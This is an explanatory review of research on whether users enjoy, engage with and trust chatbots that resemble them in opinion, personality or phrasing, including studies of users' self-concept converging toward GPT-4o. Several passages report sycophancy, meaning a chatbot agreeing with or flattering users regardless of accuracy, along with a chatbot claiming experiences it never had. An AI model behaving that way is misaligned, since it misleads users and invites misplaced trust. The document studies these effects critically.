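# Similarity between people and chatbots: its effects on enjoyment, engagement and trust

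## What it means to be aligned with a chatbot, and how enjoyment is measured

Alignment with a chatbot is the degree to which a user and a chatbot are alike, or become more alike as they talk. A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Most current ones run on a large language model, a system that learned to produce text from a very large amount of human writing. People tend to like others who resemble them, which psychologists call similarity-attraction. Researchers now ask whether people also find a chatbot more pleasant when it shares their opinions, temperament or way of writing, and whether that enjoyment leads to misplaced trust, dependence, or users becoming more like one another.

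A real exchange helps to distinguish the forms of likeness. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 people in the UK each discussed a contested question with a chatbot for three to five minutes. One participant, an extrovert who wanted limits on free speech to prevent hate speech, began by writing that social media empowers people to preach hate without considering the consequences. "Exactly! Social media amplifies voices instantly," the chatbot replied, and it called for "smart limits" to protect people. When the participant added that comments online can lead others to act, the chatbot replied, "Right! Words spark actions." A few messages later the participant proposed closing down offending sites, and the chatbot agreed.

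The participant and the chatbot share an opinion, since both want limits. They also share a temperament, at least nominally, since the participant came out as an extrovert on a questionnaire and the researchers had told the chatbot to behave like one. Their phrasing matches only in part. The chatbot takes up "social media" from the participant, and the participant writes of making people "accountable" straight after the chatbot mentions "accountability". But the participant writes long, measured sentences with no exclamation marks, while the chatbot writes in short bursts full of them.

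A chatbot can also match a person's phrasing while disagreeing with their opinion. Another extrovert who favoured limits talked to a chatbot instructed to be reserved and to argue the opposite side. It objected in every reply, repeating the participant's own words ("hurtful", "best intentions") in order to dispute them. Comparing only these two conversations would not show whether a difference in enjoyment came from the chatbot's stance or its temperament. Eder and colleagues therefore ran four versions of the chatbot, one for each combination of temperament (outgoing or reserved) and stance (for or against limits).

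A chatbot can also seem similar to a user by claiming similar experiences. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) count "claims of lived experience" among the cues that make a chatbot seem human. In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions based on shared psychological traits*, a preprint reporting three experiments on personality, Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues gave an introverted chatbot a sample reply in which it said it had gone for a solo walk and finished a book. The chatbot had done neither, so a user who also spent the morning reading shares only a claimed experience with it.

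### The other meaning of "alignment"

Researchers in AI safety use "aligned" in a different sense. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "ensuring that AI behaves as intended" as its working definition, and notes that the field has several definitions, some of them incompatible. A chatbot can resemble its user without behaving as intended, for example by endorsing the user's mistaken belief when its developer meant it to correct mistakes. The chatbot that argued against limits on speech disagreed with its user but behaved as the researchers intended.

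The two meanings of alignment overlap when talking to a chatbot changes the user's goals, which the chatbot is supposed to serve. Safety research has usually treated a person's goals as fixed and formed outside the conversation. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) argues that this assumption fails once people have relationships with AI systems, because user and system influence each other.

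### How a user and a chatbot come to be alike

A person and a chatbot may match from the start. Eder and colleagues randomly assigned the chatbot's stance on hate speech before the participant typed anything, so some participants talked to a chatbot that already agreed with them.

In mirroring, someone makes the chatbot match the user. In the third experiment of *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, 2026, the published version of the preprint), each participant filled in a personality questionnaire, and the scores went directly into the chatbot's instructions. Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user regardless of accuracy, produces mirrored opinions without anyone setting out to copy a particular person.

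Convergence means that the user becomes more like the chatbot. In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) asked 92 people to rate their own traits before and after talking to the same chatbot. These ratings measured self-concept, which is how people see their own traits.

How a user and a chatbot become similar affects the drawbacks of similarity as well as the enjoyment. Convergence changes the user, or at least the user's self-concept, while mirroring need not. If many people converge on one popular chatbot, they also become more similar to each other, which researchers call homogenisation.

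Whatever the route, a study can either compute the likeness or ask about it. Li and colleagues computed it. User and chatbot rated themselves on the same 20 traits, from "generous" and "cheerful" to "cranky" and "vain", and the distance between them is the sum of the gaps:

D = |u₁ − c₁| + |u₂ − c₂| + … + |u₂₀ − c₂₀|

u is the user's rating of a trait and c is the chatbot's, each between 0 and 1, so D is 0 for identical profiles and 20 for opposite extremes. Convergence is D before the conversation minus D after it. The chatbot's rating for "cheerful" was about 0.79, so a user whose rating rose from 0.60 to 0.65 would add 0.05 to convergence.

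Measured similarity compares the user's scores with the chatbot's profile, while perceived similarity is how alike the user feels the chatbot to be. Eder and colleagues asked about perceived similarity with items such as "The chatbot thinks like me." A related concept is shared reality, the feeling of having the same thoughts and feelings about things as one's partner. Li and colleagues measured it with eight statements, including "we saw the world in the same way". Measured and perceived similarity can differ. A user may feel similar to a chatbot whose profile is nothing like theirs because it was kind, or feel no similarity to one that exactly copies their scores because the scores don't show in what it writes.

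### Giving a chatbot a personality

Most of this research describes personality using the Big Five, five traits that each range from low to high. The instructions that Castiello and colleagues wrote for their chatbot illustrate each trait. Extraversion ranges from reserved and reflective to sociable and energetic, and conscientiousness from spontaneous or even careless to organised and precise. Openness ranges from conventional and practical to imaginative and curious, agreeableness from sceptical and blunt to warm and cooperative, and neuroticism from calm and steady to anxious and self-conscious. People usually get their scores from the Big Five Inventory, a questionnaire in which they rate how much they agree with short statements about themselves.

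Researchers give a chatbot a personality by describing it in the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. In their second experiment, Castiello and colleagues told the outgoing chatbot that it identified with statements such as "I almost always love large parties". In the third, they put the participant's five personality scores in the prompt and asked the model to reflect them in its language without naming them. Each participant also met an inverse chatbot, for which the researchers reversed every score, so that 5 became 1, 4 became 2 and 3 stayed the same. The two chatbots were therefore very different for participants with pronounced traits but nearly the same for those with scores near the middle.

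Instructions of this kind also change the chatbot's vocabulary and topics, so an experiment on personality is always partly an experiment on language. Eder and colleagues even included cues from research on how introverts write, such as using fewer words about social life.

Researchers can also measure a chatbot's personality by having it fill in a questionnaire meant for people. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), the model rates items such as "I am the life of the party" from 1 to 5. Li and colleagues, who did not set a personality for their chatbot, asked GPT-4o, the OpenAI model behind it, to rate itself from 0 to 100 on their 20 traits. They did this 100 times, shuffling the order of the traits, and averaged the ratings.

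It is unclear how much such a score means. According to *FATE-5* (2026), a paper on controlling the personality of language models, results can change with the wording of the prompt and the format of the answers, and the questionnaires may have appeared in the models' training text. The test also risks being circular. Eder and colleagues put keywords from the extroversion part of a questionnaire into the prompt, then gave the model the same questionnaire, and the outgoing version scored 5 out of 5 on all ten runs. This mostly shows that a model can repeat its instructions. Their other check is stronger evidence because it examined conversations. A second model read 50 simulated chats and correctly told outgoing from reserved chatbots in 47 of them, though judge and chatbot were both versions of GPT-5.

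### Enjoyment and its neighbours

Whether a conversation was pleasant sounds like a single question. Studies record at least five different things that bear on it.

| Measure | What it records | Example | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | How pleasant the user says the conversation was | "How much did you enjoy the conversation with the AI chatbot?" | Li and colleagues |
| Satisfaction | How well the user says the chatbot served them | "When using the chatbot, I felt it's a valuable tool for me." | Eder and colleagues |
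| Engagement | What the user does: turns taken, time spent, returning | A count of turns; the nearest questionnaire item is "I would chat with them again" | Eder and colleagues (turns), Castiello and colleagues (item) |
| Affiliation | A combined rating of feeling similar, close and understood, enjoying the chat and wanting another | "I felt that they understood me" | Castiello and colleagues |
| Trust | How willing the user is to rely on the chatbot | "I can trust the chatbot." | Eder and colleagues |

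Satisfaction and enjoyment have separate names, but the questionnaires used to measure them overlap. Two of the five satisfaction items that Eder and colleagues used are "I enjoyed using the chatbot" and "It was pleasant to have a conversation with the chatbot", so their satisfaction results are to a fair extent results about enjoyment.

Affiliation scores need more careful interpretation because they include perceived similarity. Castiello and colleagues average six items, each scored from −2 to +2, and two of them ask directly whether the chatbot was similar or different. If a user switches from "disagree" to "agree" on the first and from "agree" to "disagree" on the second, and answers the other four as before, affiliation rises by two thirds of a point with no gain in enjoyment. People answer the six items much alike, and the total closely tracks an established scale of conversational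 connection, but a rise in the average does not show which items rose. Readers can find that out by looking at the items separately, which the supplement to the preprint makes possible.

Engagement is probably the easiest of the five to misread. Someone who asks for a recipe without nuts, gets one with almonds, complains, gets walnuts and complains again has taken three turns and enjoyed none of them. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), a pilot in which people reported on their own use of language models, participants called 30.0% of conversations with follow-up prompts failures, against 12.0% of those that ended after a single exchange. Interviews in *Feedback by Design* (2026) point to a reason: a common first response to a bad answer was to rephrase the request or just repeat it. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Using LLMs to Investigate Correlations of Conversational Follow-up Queries with User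 Satisfaction*, saw something similar in 2,061 logged exchanges with a commercial search chatbot, where requests that clarified or swapped a condition went with lower satisfaction. (Trained evaluators gave those ratings, so "satisfaction" there is an outsider's judgement.)

These were mostly people with a task to finish, and hard tasks may produce both more turns and more failures. A long conversation about someone's childhood may well be long because it is going well. The turn count alone cannot distinguish the two cases. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and gives more weight to whether users did what they came to do and whether they come back. Coming back is the better sign of the two, though people also come back out of habit or dependence. In experiments, researchers also often set the length of the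 conversation. Castiello and colleagues required 24 turns in their third experiment, so the number of turns there cannot be used to measure enjoyment.

Trust can also differ from enjoyment and engagement. One *MonitrLLM* participant went through 16 follow-up exchanges, rated the conversation 4 out of 5, and called the answers "helpful, but wasn't accurate about 10% of the time". This participant was satisfied but had some idea of when to be careful. Over-trust means trusting a chatbot more than its reliability warrants, so identifying it requires checking how often the chatbot is right as well as how highly users rate "I can trust the chatbot".

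### Reading the numbers

A correlation, written r, measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. It runs from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to +1. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, longer conversations tended to show more convergence (r = 0.245). Squaring that gives 0.06, so differences in length account for only about 6% of the differences in convergence.

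The effect size d is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the experiment by Eder and colleagues, ratings on a five-point scale spread by roughly one point around the average, so d = 0.2 there means a difference of about a fifth of a point. If scores are bell-shaped, about 58% of the higher group would then score above the lower group's average, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. Small effects take many participants to detect. Eder and colleagues calculated that they needed about 900 for d = 0.2. Castiello and colleagues planned on 90 for d = 0.3. They needed so few largely because every participant talked to both chatbots and served as their own comparison.

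In random assignment, chance decides which version of the chatbot each person gets. The groups then differ at the start only by luck, so if one group enjoys the conversation clearly more, the version is the likely cause. When everyone uses both versions, as in the study by Castiello and colleagues, chance decides the order, so that novelty or fatigue does not favour one chatbot.

Random assignment supports causal claims only about what was assigned, which in the experiment by Li and colleagues was the topic, personal or impersonal. Participants were not assigned to converge with the chatbot, so the finding that those who converged more also enjoyed the conversation more is a correlation. Convergence may have made the chat more pleasant, or people who were enjoying themselves may have picked up more of the chatbot's manner. Mood could also produce both. The chatbot rated itself about 79 out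 of 100 for "cheerful" and 13 for "cranky", so users who left in good spirits would move towards its profile by rating themselves as more cheerful and less cranky. They would also report more enjoyment, even if similarity contributed nothing.

Eder and colleagues were better able to isolate the effect of alignment because they randomly assigned the chatbot's stance, though not the participant's. Suppose supporters of a policy rate a chatbot that also supports it more highly than opponents do. Supporters might simply give higher ratings in general. But if opponents rate a chatbot that opposes the policy more highly than supporters do, supporters' generosity cannot be the explanation.

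## Why likeness might please: theory and early experiments with computers

Four psychological theories suggest why people might or might not enjoy talking to a chatbot that resembles them. All four come from the study of people, and they disagree about what makes a conversation enjoyable.

### Four explanations of liking

Similarity-attraction is the oldest of the four as a research programme. The psychologist Donn Byrne supported it with experiments in the 1960s. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes, with items such as "In general, I enjoy gardening", then read a stranger's answers and rated how likeable the stranger seemed. The researchers had invented the stranger and made up the answers to agree with the participant's on a chosen share of items. The larger that share, the more participants liked the stranger.

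Byrne explained this by reward. People can't check most of their opinions against facts, so they find it reassuring to hear someone else voice them, and they come to like that person. A like-minded partner is also easier to predict, which makes conversation less risky. Other psychologists treat agreement as information. On their account, people infer that a stranger who shares their views on important matters probably has other qualities they admire. *A meta-analytic investigation of the processes underlying the similarity-attraction effect* (Montoya and Horton, 2013) compared the two explanations across 240 laboratory studies, looking at details such as how central the attitudes were. The explanations lead to different predictions for chatbots. Agreement may be rewarding wherever it comes from, but when a machine agrees with everyone, its agreement is no evidence of its qualities. If the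 information account is right, users who learn that a chatbot has been instructed to agree should stop liking it for agreeing.

Complementarity is the rival view that people like partners whose traits complete their own. Someone who likes to take charge may get on best with someone happy to follow, since two people who both want to lead will compete. In its usual form, the theory predicts that opposites suit each other in dominance, but that warm people suit other warm people. So a dominant user should prefer a deferential chatbot, and a friendly user should prefer a friendly one. By extension, an introvert might welcome a chatbot that carries the conversation.

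Communication accommodation theory holds that speakers shift their speech towards a listener's to show closeness or win approval, and away from it to mark distance. It grew out of Howard Giles's work in 1973 on how people adjust their speech to their listeners. Researchers had mostly dismissed such variation as noise, according to an account of Giles's career in *Language Communication and Intergroup Relations*. In the current version, set out in *New directions for, and panaceas arising from, Communication Accommodation Theory* (Giles, Markowitz and Clementson, 2025), listeners' responses matter as much as speakers' adjustments. *Communication Accommodation Theory*, a textbook chapter from Montgomery College, gives the example of a speaker who adopts the listener's accent, which the listener may take as friendliness or mockery.

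On a strict reading, then, users should reward a chatbot for coming closer. Suppose two chatbots end a conversation writing exactly as the user does, but only one of them started out differently. That one should be better liked, because the other made no visible effort. If users like both equally, resemblance is enough and accommodation adds nothing. (The theory concerns speech. Whether people's views of themselves also move together is a separate matter.)

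According to shared reality theory, the pleasure of likeness comes from seeing the world the same way. Two people with opposite temperaments can enjoy discovering that they both find a film absurd. In *Merged Minds*, Rossignac-Milon, Bolger and colleagues argue that sharing a view of the world meets needs for both connection with others and certainty about what is true. In their questionnaire, people rate whether they and their partner, whatever the topic, often think of things at the same moment, anticipate each other's next remark, or develop a joint perspective through discussion.

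The researchers tested the scale on couples, friends and strangers across nine studies. In the study closest to a chat with a machine, they paired 232 strangers for a 12-minute text conversation about two ambiguous pictures. Each pair had to work out what was happening in the scenes, such as why a man in a hooded sweatshirt was talking to a man with a pipe. Afterwards, each person rated how much shared reality they had felt and whether they had "clicked". The two ratings were strongly related (standardised coefficient β = 0.85). People who scored one standard deviation higher on shared reality scored, on average, 0.85 standard deviations higher on clicking.

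Much of this overlaps with feeling alike. When Rossignac-Milon and colleagues adjusted for how similar people felt to their partner in general, the coefficient for clicking fell to 0.36, and the one for wanting to continue the discussion fell from 0.65 to 0.16. Neither fell to zero, so shared reality isn't identical to perceived similarity. But people gave all these ratings together, right after the chat, so a good mood could have raised every one.

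The same study also found that people who felt more shared reality trusted their partner more as a source of truth about the pictures (β = 0.73). Some of that trust would be reasonable if the pair had interpreted the pictures the same way, but the coefficient was still 0.48 after the researchers controlled for agreement. The partner was a stranger with no better view of the scenes than anyone else. If chatbots produce the same feeling, people may find them more credible regardless of their accuracy.

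### Measured and perceived similarity between people

Byrne's participants could hardly miss the similarity, since it was nearly all they knew about the stranger, whereas real acquaintances have to discover it. In 2008 Montoya, Horton and Kirchner pooled 313 studies of similarity and attraction and found that the strength of the effect depended heavily on how much contact people had. *Perceived, not actual, similarity predicts initial attraction in a live romantic context* (Tidwell, Eastwick and Finkel, 2013) summarises their figures. Measured similarity correlated with attraction at r = 0.59 when people had not interacted (a table in the meta-analysis itself has 0.54), at 0.21 in short interactions of up to a few hours, and at 0.08 in existing relationships, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Perceived similarity correlated with attraction at 0.39, and the amount of contact made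 no clear difference.

Squaring those numbers shows that measured similarity accounts for roughly a third of the differences in how much people like a stranger they know only on paper, but about 4% of the differences after a short meeting. A chatbot has something in common with both cases. Like Byrne's stranger, it is invented and can be tailored to the participant, but the user also talks to it. In most experiments the user never sees the chatbot's profile, so the figure for short meetings is probably the better guide. If so, any effect of matched personality would be small, and easy to miss in a small study.

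Tidwell and colleagues then tested both kinds of similarity in live meetings. They invited 187 students to speed-dating events, where each had four-minute dates with about a dozen people. About 11 days earlier the students had described their own traits, attitudes and interests. After each date they rated how much they liked the partner, how the partner scored on 14 traits, and how similar the two of them seemed. This gave the researchers three ways to predict liking:

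| Kind of similarity | How the researchers obtained it | Link with liking (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | Each partner's self-description, compared | 0.005 |
| Perceived, trait by trait | A student's self-description compared with their rating of the partner | 0.050 |
| Perceived, in general | Two items, on having "a lot in common" and "similar personalities" | 0.75 |

Measured similarity had almost no effect. Only three of 26 comparisons were statistically significant, and in two of those (dependability and friendliness) people preferred partners less like them. A second method of analysis raised the average effect to 0.020, which was statistically significant but still tiny.

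The 0.75 may not mean that feeling similar makes people like each other. If students liked a partner because they saw their own qualities in them, the trait-by-trait measure (the middle row of the table) should also predict liking well, but it barely does. The general items may partly measure liking itself, because after a good date people say they had a lot in common. Two of the four liking items, "I really liked my interaction partner" and one about having "a real connection", are close in meaning to having a lot in common.

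Speed-dating studies also showed a statistical problem that matters for chatbots. Nearly everyone likes attractive partners. If most people also consider themselves fairly attractive, attractive partners will tend to be both similar to them and popular, and similarity will seem to cause the popularity. Tidwell and colleagues found that several such effects appeared when they left each person's own score out of the analysis and vanished when they put it back. A later speed-dating study of 397 singles, *Is (actual or perceptual) personality similarity associated with attraction in initial romantic encounters?*, likewise warns that earlier methods sometimes produced spurious similarity effects. The same problem can arise with a cheerful chatbot and users who mostly think themselves cheerful, so an analysis has to separate liking for cheerfulness from liking for similarity.

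The pattern extends beyond first dates. PsyPost's *Similarity in long‑term romantic couples probably matters less than we think* reports on a review of research on couples that found only a modest and inconsistent link between similarity and how well relationships went. Romance is, however, a poor model for asking a chatbot about space exploration.

### A machine that only has to seem similar

Two people usually seem alike because they have something in common, or because they happen to misread each other. A developer can instead make a chatbot seem like its users by writing the similarity into its prompt, or by telling users that the system has matched the chatbot to them.

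Some of the cues are just phrases. In the study of ambiguous pictures, independent observers read the transcripts and rated how often each pair voiced agreement ("I totally agree"), said they had been thinking the same thing, made the same remark at nearly the same time, or built on each other's ideas. Pairs who did this more also reported more shared reality (β = 0.44). Between people, such remarks are some evidence of agreement, because a partner who disagrees will often say so. A language model can easily open every reply with "Exactly!", and the chatbot that agreed about hate speech came close to doing so.

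People may also respond to simply being told that they match. In a well-known dating experiment, Byrne and two colleagues truthfully told couples how well their attitudes matched before sending them out together. Tidwell and colleagues object that this announcement alone could have produced the result. Rossignac-Milon and colleagues later came close to testing this, using false information. Romantic partners silently rated fabrics, foods and colours, then saw a score for how similar their sensory experiences were, supposedly computed by a program called Calibrix. The program did not exist, and couples were randomly assigned an overlap of either 31.8% or 82.4%, shown next to a supposed average of 57.1%. When the partners then watched a slideshow together, those with the high score felt more on the same wavelength, averaging 4.29 against 3.79, a gap of a little under half a standard deviation.

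An invented number changed how alike people felt, even when they were partners who had known each other for years. It did not change their mood or their satisfaction with the relationship, and they had been told that differences could also be good. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a feeling of likeness can be manufactured than that the feeling brings pleasure.

Couples who had reported a strong shared reality before the experiment responded to the low score by agreeing more in the conversation that followed, bringing up more private jokes and memories, and using words in more similar ways. Couples with a weaker shared reality did not. People who value a common outlook apparently work to restore it. If users do the same with a chatbot, likeness at the end of a chat would be partly their own doing, and as much a result of wanting to get along as a cause of it.

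### The first tests with computers

This matters for chatbots only if people react socially to computers as well as to each other. Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford argued in the 1990s that they do. In their research programme, Computers are Social Actors, they took findings about how people treat one another, replaced one person with a computer, and tested whether the findings held. *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?* (Nass, Moon and colleagues, 1995) applied this method to similarity-attraction.

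The researchers gave 48 people a personality test and classed each as dominant or submissive. Each person then worked with a computer on the desert survival problem, an exercise in which partners judge what would help them if they were stranded in a desert. The dominant computer used assertions and commands, expressed high confidence and always went first. The submissive one used questions and suggestions, expressed little confidence and went second. Both gave the same underlying information. All the replies were scripted in advance, and the software did not process language.

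Participants recognised the two personalities, and neither computer was better liked or seemed more competent overall. But people paired with a computer like themselves rated it as warmer and more competent, found the interaction more satisfying and were more pleased with their own performance. Calculated from the published statistics, the advantage of matching is about d = 0.66 for satisfaction and d = 0.98 for competence. These would be large effects for changes in phrasing and turn order. They also go against complementarity theory, which predicts that opposites do best on dominance, the trait matched here.

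The main weakness is the small sample. With 24 matched and 24 mismatched people, the satisfaction result is compatible with an effect anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.2. A study of this size would miss a true effect of 0.5 more than half the time, so significant results from small studies tend to overestimate the effect.

Nass and Kwan Min Lee extended the test to speech in *Does Computer-Synthesized Speech Manifest Personality?* (2001). In their first experiment, 72 introverts and extroverts visited a bookselling website and listened to five book reviews in an obviously synthetic voice. Half heard an extroverted voice, which was faster, louder, higher and more varied in pitch, and the rest heard an introverted one. Listeners liked the voice, the reviews and the reviewer better when the voice matched their own personality. A second experiment, on an auction site, also varied the personality of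 the written descriptions. Listeners again preferred a voice that matched their own personality, and they also liked the voice better when it suited the text.

Another experiment from the same group found the reverse. In *Consistency of Personality in Interactive Characters* (2000), Katherine Isbister and Nass had people work on the desert problem with an on-screen character whose words and posture could each be extroverted or introverted. People again preferred characters whose words and posture matched, but they tended to prefer a character whose personality was the opposite of their own.

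Differences between the traits studied don't easily explain these conflicting results. Complementarity theory makes its clearest prediction for dominance, yet Nass and colleagues found a preference for similarity on that trait. For extraversion, people preferred similar voices but different characters. Perhaps a character with a body seems more like a separate partner, whose strengths can make up for one's weaknesses, than a voice reading a review does. With samples this small, chance is at least as good an explanation. According to Eder and colleagues' account of a later experiment with an online restaurant-ranking system, dominant participants rated a dominant system more positively and submissive participants a submissive one, but matching made neither system more persuasive.

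An advantage of scripted systems over today's chatbots was that researchers could hold the content fixed and vary only its delivery. But the computer could not react to the user. It couldn't take up a user's phrase or become gentler with a hesitant user, so it could not accommodate them. It also couldn't finish a thought the user had started, which ruled out much of what people describe as shared reality. Because it could not give in when a user pushed back, nobody could study sycophancy as it arises in conversation. The sessions were also short and the task was set, so they could not show whether a match that pleases during one desert exercise becomes tedious by the tenth conversation.

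Introverts talking to an introverted chatbot are a good test case because the theories lead to different predictions for this pairing, and Eder and colleagues found that introverts rated such a chatbot as less trustworthy and competent.

| Theory | Prediction for an introvert offered an introverted chatbot | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity-attraction | The introvert enjoys it more than an outgoing one | Introverts like the outgoing chatbot as much or more |
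| Complementarity | The introvert enjoys it less, since neither side carries the conversation | Introverts prefer the introverted chatbot |
| Accommodation | A chatbot that grows quieter to suit the user pleases more than one that was quiet from the start | Both please equally |
| Shared reality | Enjoyment depends on whether the two seem to see the topic alike, whatever their temperaments | Matching temperament adds enjoyment without any rise in shared reality |

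## When users come to see themselves as more like the chatbot

After a conversation, two people tend to describe themselves more similarly than they did before. In *Self-views converge during enjoyable conversations* (2024), the psychologist Christopher Welker and colleagues found this among 96 people who rated their own traits and then had a short conversation with each of the three others in their group. The more a pair's self-ratings converged, the more they enjoyed the conversation and the more willing they were to talk again, provided that both people's ratings had shifted.

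Welker writes on a personal website that convergence was "especially strong in enjoyable conversations". This correlation doesn't show whether people enjoyed the conversations because they grew more alike, or grew more alike because they were enjoying them. The finding is also hard to apply to chatbots, because it requires both partners to become more like each other, and a chatbot may not change.

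Other kinds of convergence don't always go with enjoyment. *Hyperscanning shows friends explore and strangers converge* followed 60 pairs, half of them friends, through a structured conversation. Strangers grew more alike in their language and brain activity, whereas friends grew less alike and covered more varied topics. Strangers enjoyed themselves more when their conversation resembled the friends'. How people talk is separate from how they see themselves, so both findings can be true.

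### Convergence without a conversation

The self-ratings might have converged even if nobody had talked. In *Not only self-views but also any ratings converge without conversations*, Izuma and Kakinuma (2025) pointed out that the original study had no group that rated itself twice without a conversation in between. They argued that people answer a questionnaire less erratically the second time, and that this alone can make two people look more alike.

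They showed how with a simulation. For each simulated person, a computer drew 60 "true" self-ratings with an average of 50 and a spread of 18. It gave the partner 60 true ratings that resembled the first set to a chosen degree. To produce the first questionnaire, it added random error with a spread of 10 to every rating, representing the mistakes people make when they judge how loyal or nosy they are. For the second, it kept the same true ratings and changed only the size of the error. Whenever the partners' true ratings were positively correlated and the error shrank, the two appeared to converge.

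The reason is easiest to see in a correlation. Error blurs whatever pattern two people share, so the correlation between their recorded ratings is roughly

recorded r = true r × s² / (s² + e²)

where s is the spread of the true ratings and e the spread of the error. Suppose the true correlation is 0.5. With the simulation's starting values, the recorded correlation is 0.38. If the error then falls from 10 to 5, it rises to 0.46, although neither person has changed their mind about anything. Most people do share a pattern, since nearly everyone claims to be more loyal than whiny. Izuma and Kakinuma checked with Welker's team that the original data met both conditions.

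Izuma and Kakinuma then ran two online studies without any conversation. Participants rated 60 traits several times, doing about ten minutes of addition between rounds. In one study they rated how well each trait described them, and in the other how good or bad the trait was. Pairs of participants' ratings converged in both studies, and even when the researchers compared one person's self-ratings with another person's opinions of the traits, where social influence could not be the cause. The effect was smaller than in the original study. The researchers attribute this partly to the short gap between rounds, which encourages people to repeat their earlier answers.

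Welker, Wheatley and Meyer (2025), in *Reply to Izuma and Kakinuma*, recruited 64 people to rate themselves twice, at least 24 hours apart, without any conversation. These people also converged, which supports Izuma and Kakinuma's main point, but people who had talked converged more. The difference was d = 0.54 across all the conversations and d = 0.28 up to the end of the first. The smaller figure is the fairer comparison because both groups had answered exactly twice by then, and error may keep shrinking with further rounds. However, it is less certain statistically (p = 0.021, where p is the probability of a gap at least this large if talking made no difference).

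The control group was recruited separately and later, so participants were not randomly assigned to talk or not. Even so, some of the convergence between people is probably real. The link with enjoyment is less certain because the reply does not address it, although Izuma and Kakinuma had said that differences between pairs also needed re-examining. Attention might explain the link, since people who are absorbed in a study may both answer more consistently and enjoy themselves more.

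### Nine minutes with GPT-4o

Li and colleagues used this design with a chatbot, asking people to rate themselves before and after talking to it. They recruited 110 people in the United States and kept the 92 who finished. They randomly assigned each participant a list of questions to discuss with GPT-4o by text. The questions were either personal, such as what they would do with unlimited time and money, or impersonal, such as "Why are cats so popular on the internet?" Chats had to last at least five minutes and ten turns, and averaged nine minutes and 21 turns.

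Convergence is the fall in the sum of the gaps between the user's trait ratings and the chatbot's. The example below shows how it is calculated for three of the traits, treating the averages for all 92 users as one person's ratings.

| Trait | Chatbot | User before | User after | Gap before | Gap after | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 0.785 | 0.608 | 0.636 | 0.177 | 0.149 | 0.028 |
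| Cranky | 0.133 | 0.323 | 0.261 | 0.190 | 0.128 | 0.062 |
| Organised | 0.681 | 0.744 | 0.750 | 0.063 | 0.069 | −0.006 |

This user has converged by 0.084 over the three traits, despite moving slightly away from the chatbot on being organised.

Over all 20 traits, participants moved closer to the chatbot by 0.251 on average. The distance fell from 4.188 to 3.832 in the group with personal topics and from 4.545 to 4.384 in the group with impersonal topics. The larger fall, 0.356, is less than two points per trait on the 100-point sliders that participants used. Counting every change in either direction, the average participant's answers shifted by 1.568 between the two questionnaires, so the net movement toward the chatbot was only about a sixth of the total.

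Longer chats were linked to greater convergence, but the chatting may not have caused it. Participants chose how long to continue past the minimum, so those who liked the chatbot may have stayed longer. How much users differed from the chatbot at the start had no clear effect.

Most people seem not to have noticed any change. In the personal group, 33 of 46 said they saw themselves no differently. Li and colleagues also checked whether the chatbot had been telling users what they were like, and found the questionnaire's traits in only 13 of 1,919 turns. But they searched by keyword, which would miss praise for someone's courage or kindness that used none of the 20 words on the list.

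### What the distance can and cannot measure

The distance between a user's self-rating and the chatbot's is simple to compute, but it can miss real changes in how users see themselves. If the chatbot rates itself 0.75 for confidence and a user goes from 0.60 to 0.90, the distance is 0.15 both times, so the user shows no convergence despite having changed a great deal. A user who starts with exactly the chatbot's rating can only move away from it, so ordinary fluctuations in their rating count as divergence.

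The measure can also show convergence that never happened. Suppose a user's true rating for sincerity equals the chatbot's, but the user's answer is off by 0.10 on the first questionnaire and by 0.05 on the second. The gap halves, and the user appears to have converged by 0.05. On a trait where the user's true rating is well away from the chatbot's, errors in either direction cancel out on average, so steadier answers don't change the average gap. The repeated-rating problem therefore applies here too, but it works differently than it does between two people, arising on the traits where users already resembled the chatbot.

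The single total in Li and colleagues' measure also mixes different kinds of change. Two users could score the same convergence, one by becoming more outgoing and the other by giving less extreme answers. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a study of how talking to language models temporarily shifts people's value priorities, separates changes in the direction of people's profiles from changes in how widely the profiles spread.

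### The impersonal topics as a control

Li and colleagues argue that the results from their impersonal group rule out the repeated-rating objection, because both groups filled in the same questionnaires and only the personal group converged to a statistically significant degree. But the impersonal group's distance also fell, by 0.161, nearly half as much as the personal group's. Taken alone, that fall has a p of about 0.046, below the usual threshold of 0.05. Li and colleagues were comparing four averages, which makes six pairs, so they multiplied p by six to guard against false positives, giving 0.279. The correction is reasonable, but a non-significant result after it is not evidence that the impersonal group didn't converge.

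The personal group's fall was 0.195 larger than the other group's (p = 0.026). Because topics were assigned at random, answering twice cannot explain this difference. A little over half of the personal group's convergence therefore seems to come from something about personal conversations. The rest could be the statistical artefact or the effect of any friendly chat, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

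It is also unclear whether the chatbot's personality produced the extra convergence. People who have just spent nine minutes thinking about their own lives may describe themselves more consistently. That would shrink the error more in the personal group, so the artefact could again explain the difference. The personal questions also leaned towards happy subjects, such as a proud accomplishment, a treasured memory, the best gift users had received and what they were most grateful for. Writing about these might make people think a little better of themselves even without a chatbot. A third group that answered the same questions in an empty document would have shown how much the chatbot added.

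### Users who become more alike

If everyone moves towards the same profile, they should also move towards one another. Li and colleagues found that the average distance between users, across all pairs in the personal group, fell by about 5%, from 5.319 to 5.065.

The reported test treats 1,035 pairs as independent observations, but they come from only 46 people, each of whom appears in 45 pairs. One participant who gave more typical answers the second time could therefore shorten dozens of distances at once. This makes the evidence weaker than the reported t of −10.0 suggests, where anything beyond about 2 in either direction is conventionally significant. As a rough guide, a fall of the same standardised size (d = 0.31) across 46 independent observations would give a t of about 2.1, just past that threshold. A better test would resample people instead of pairs.

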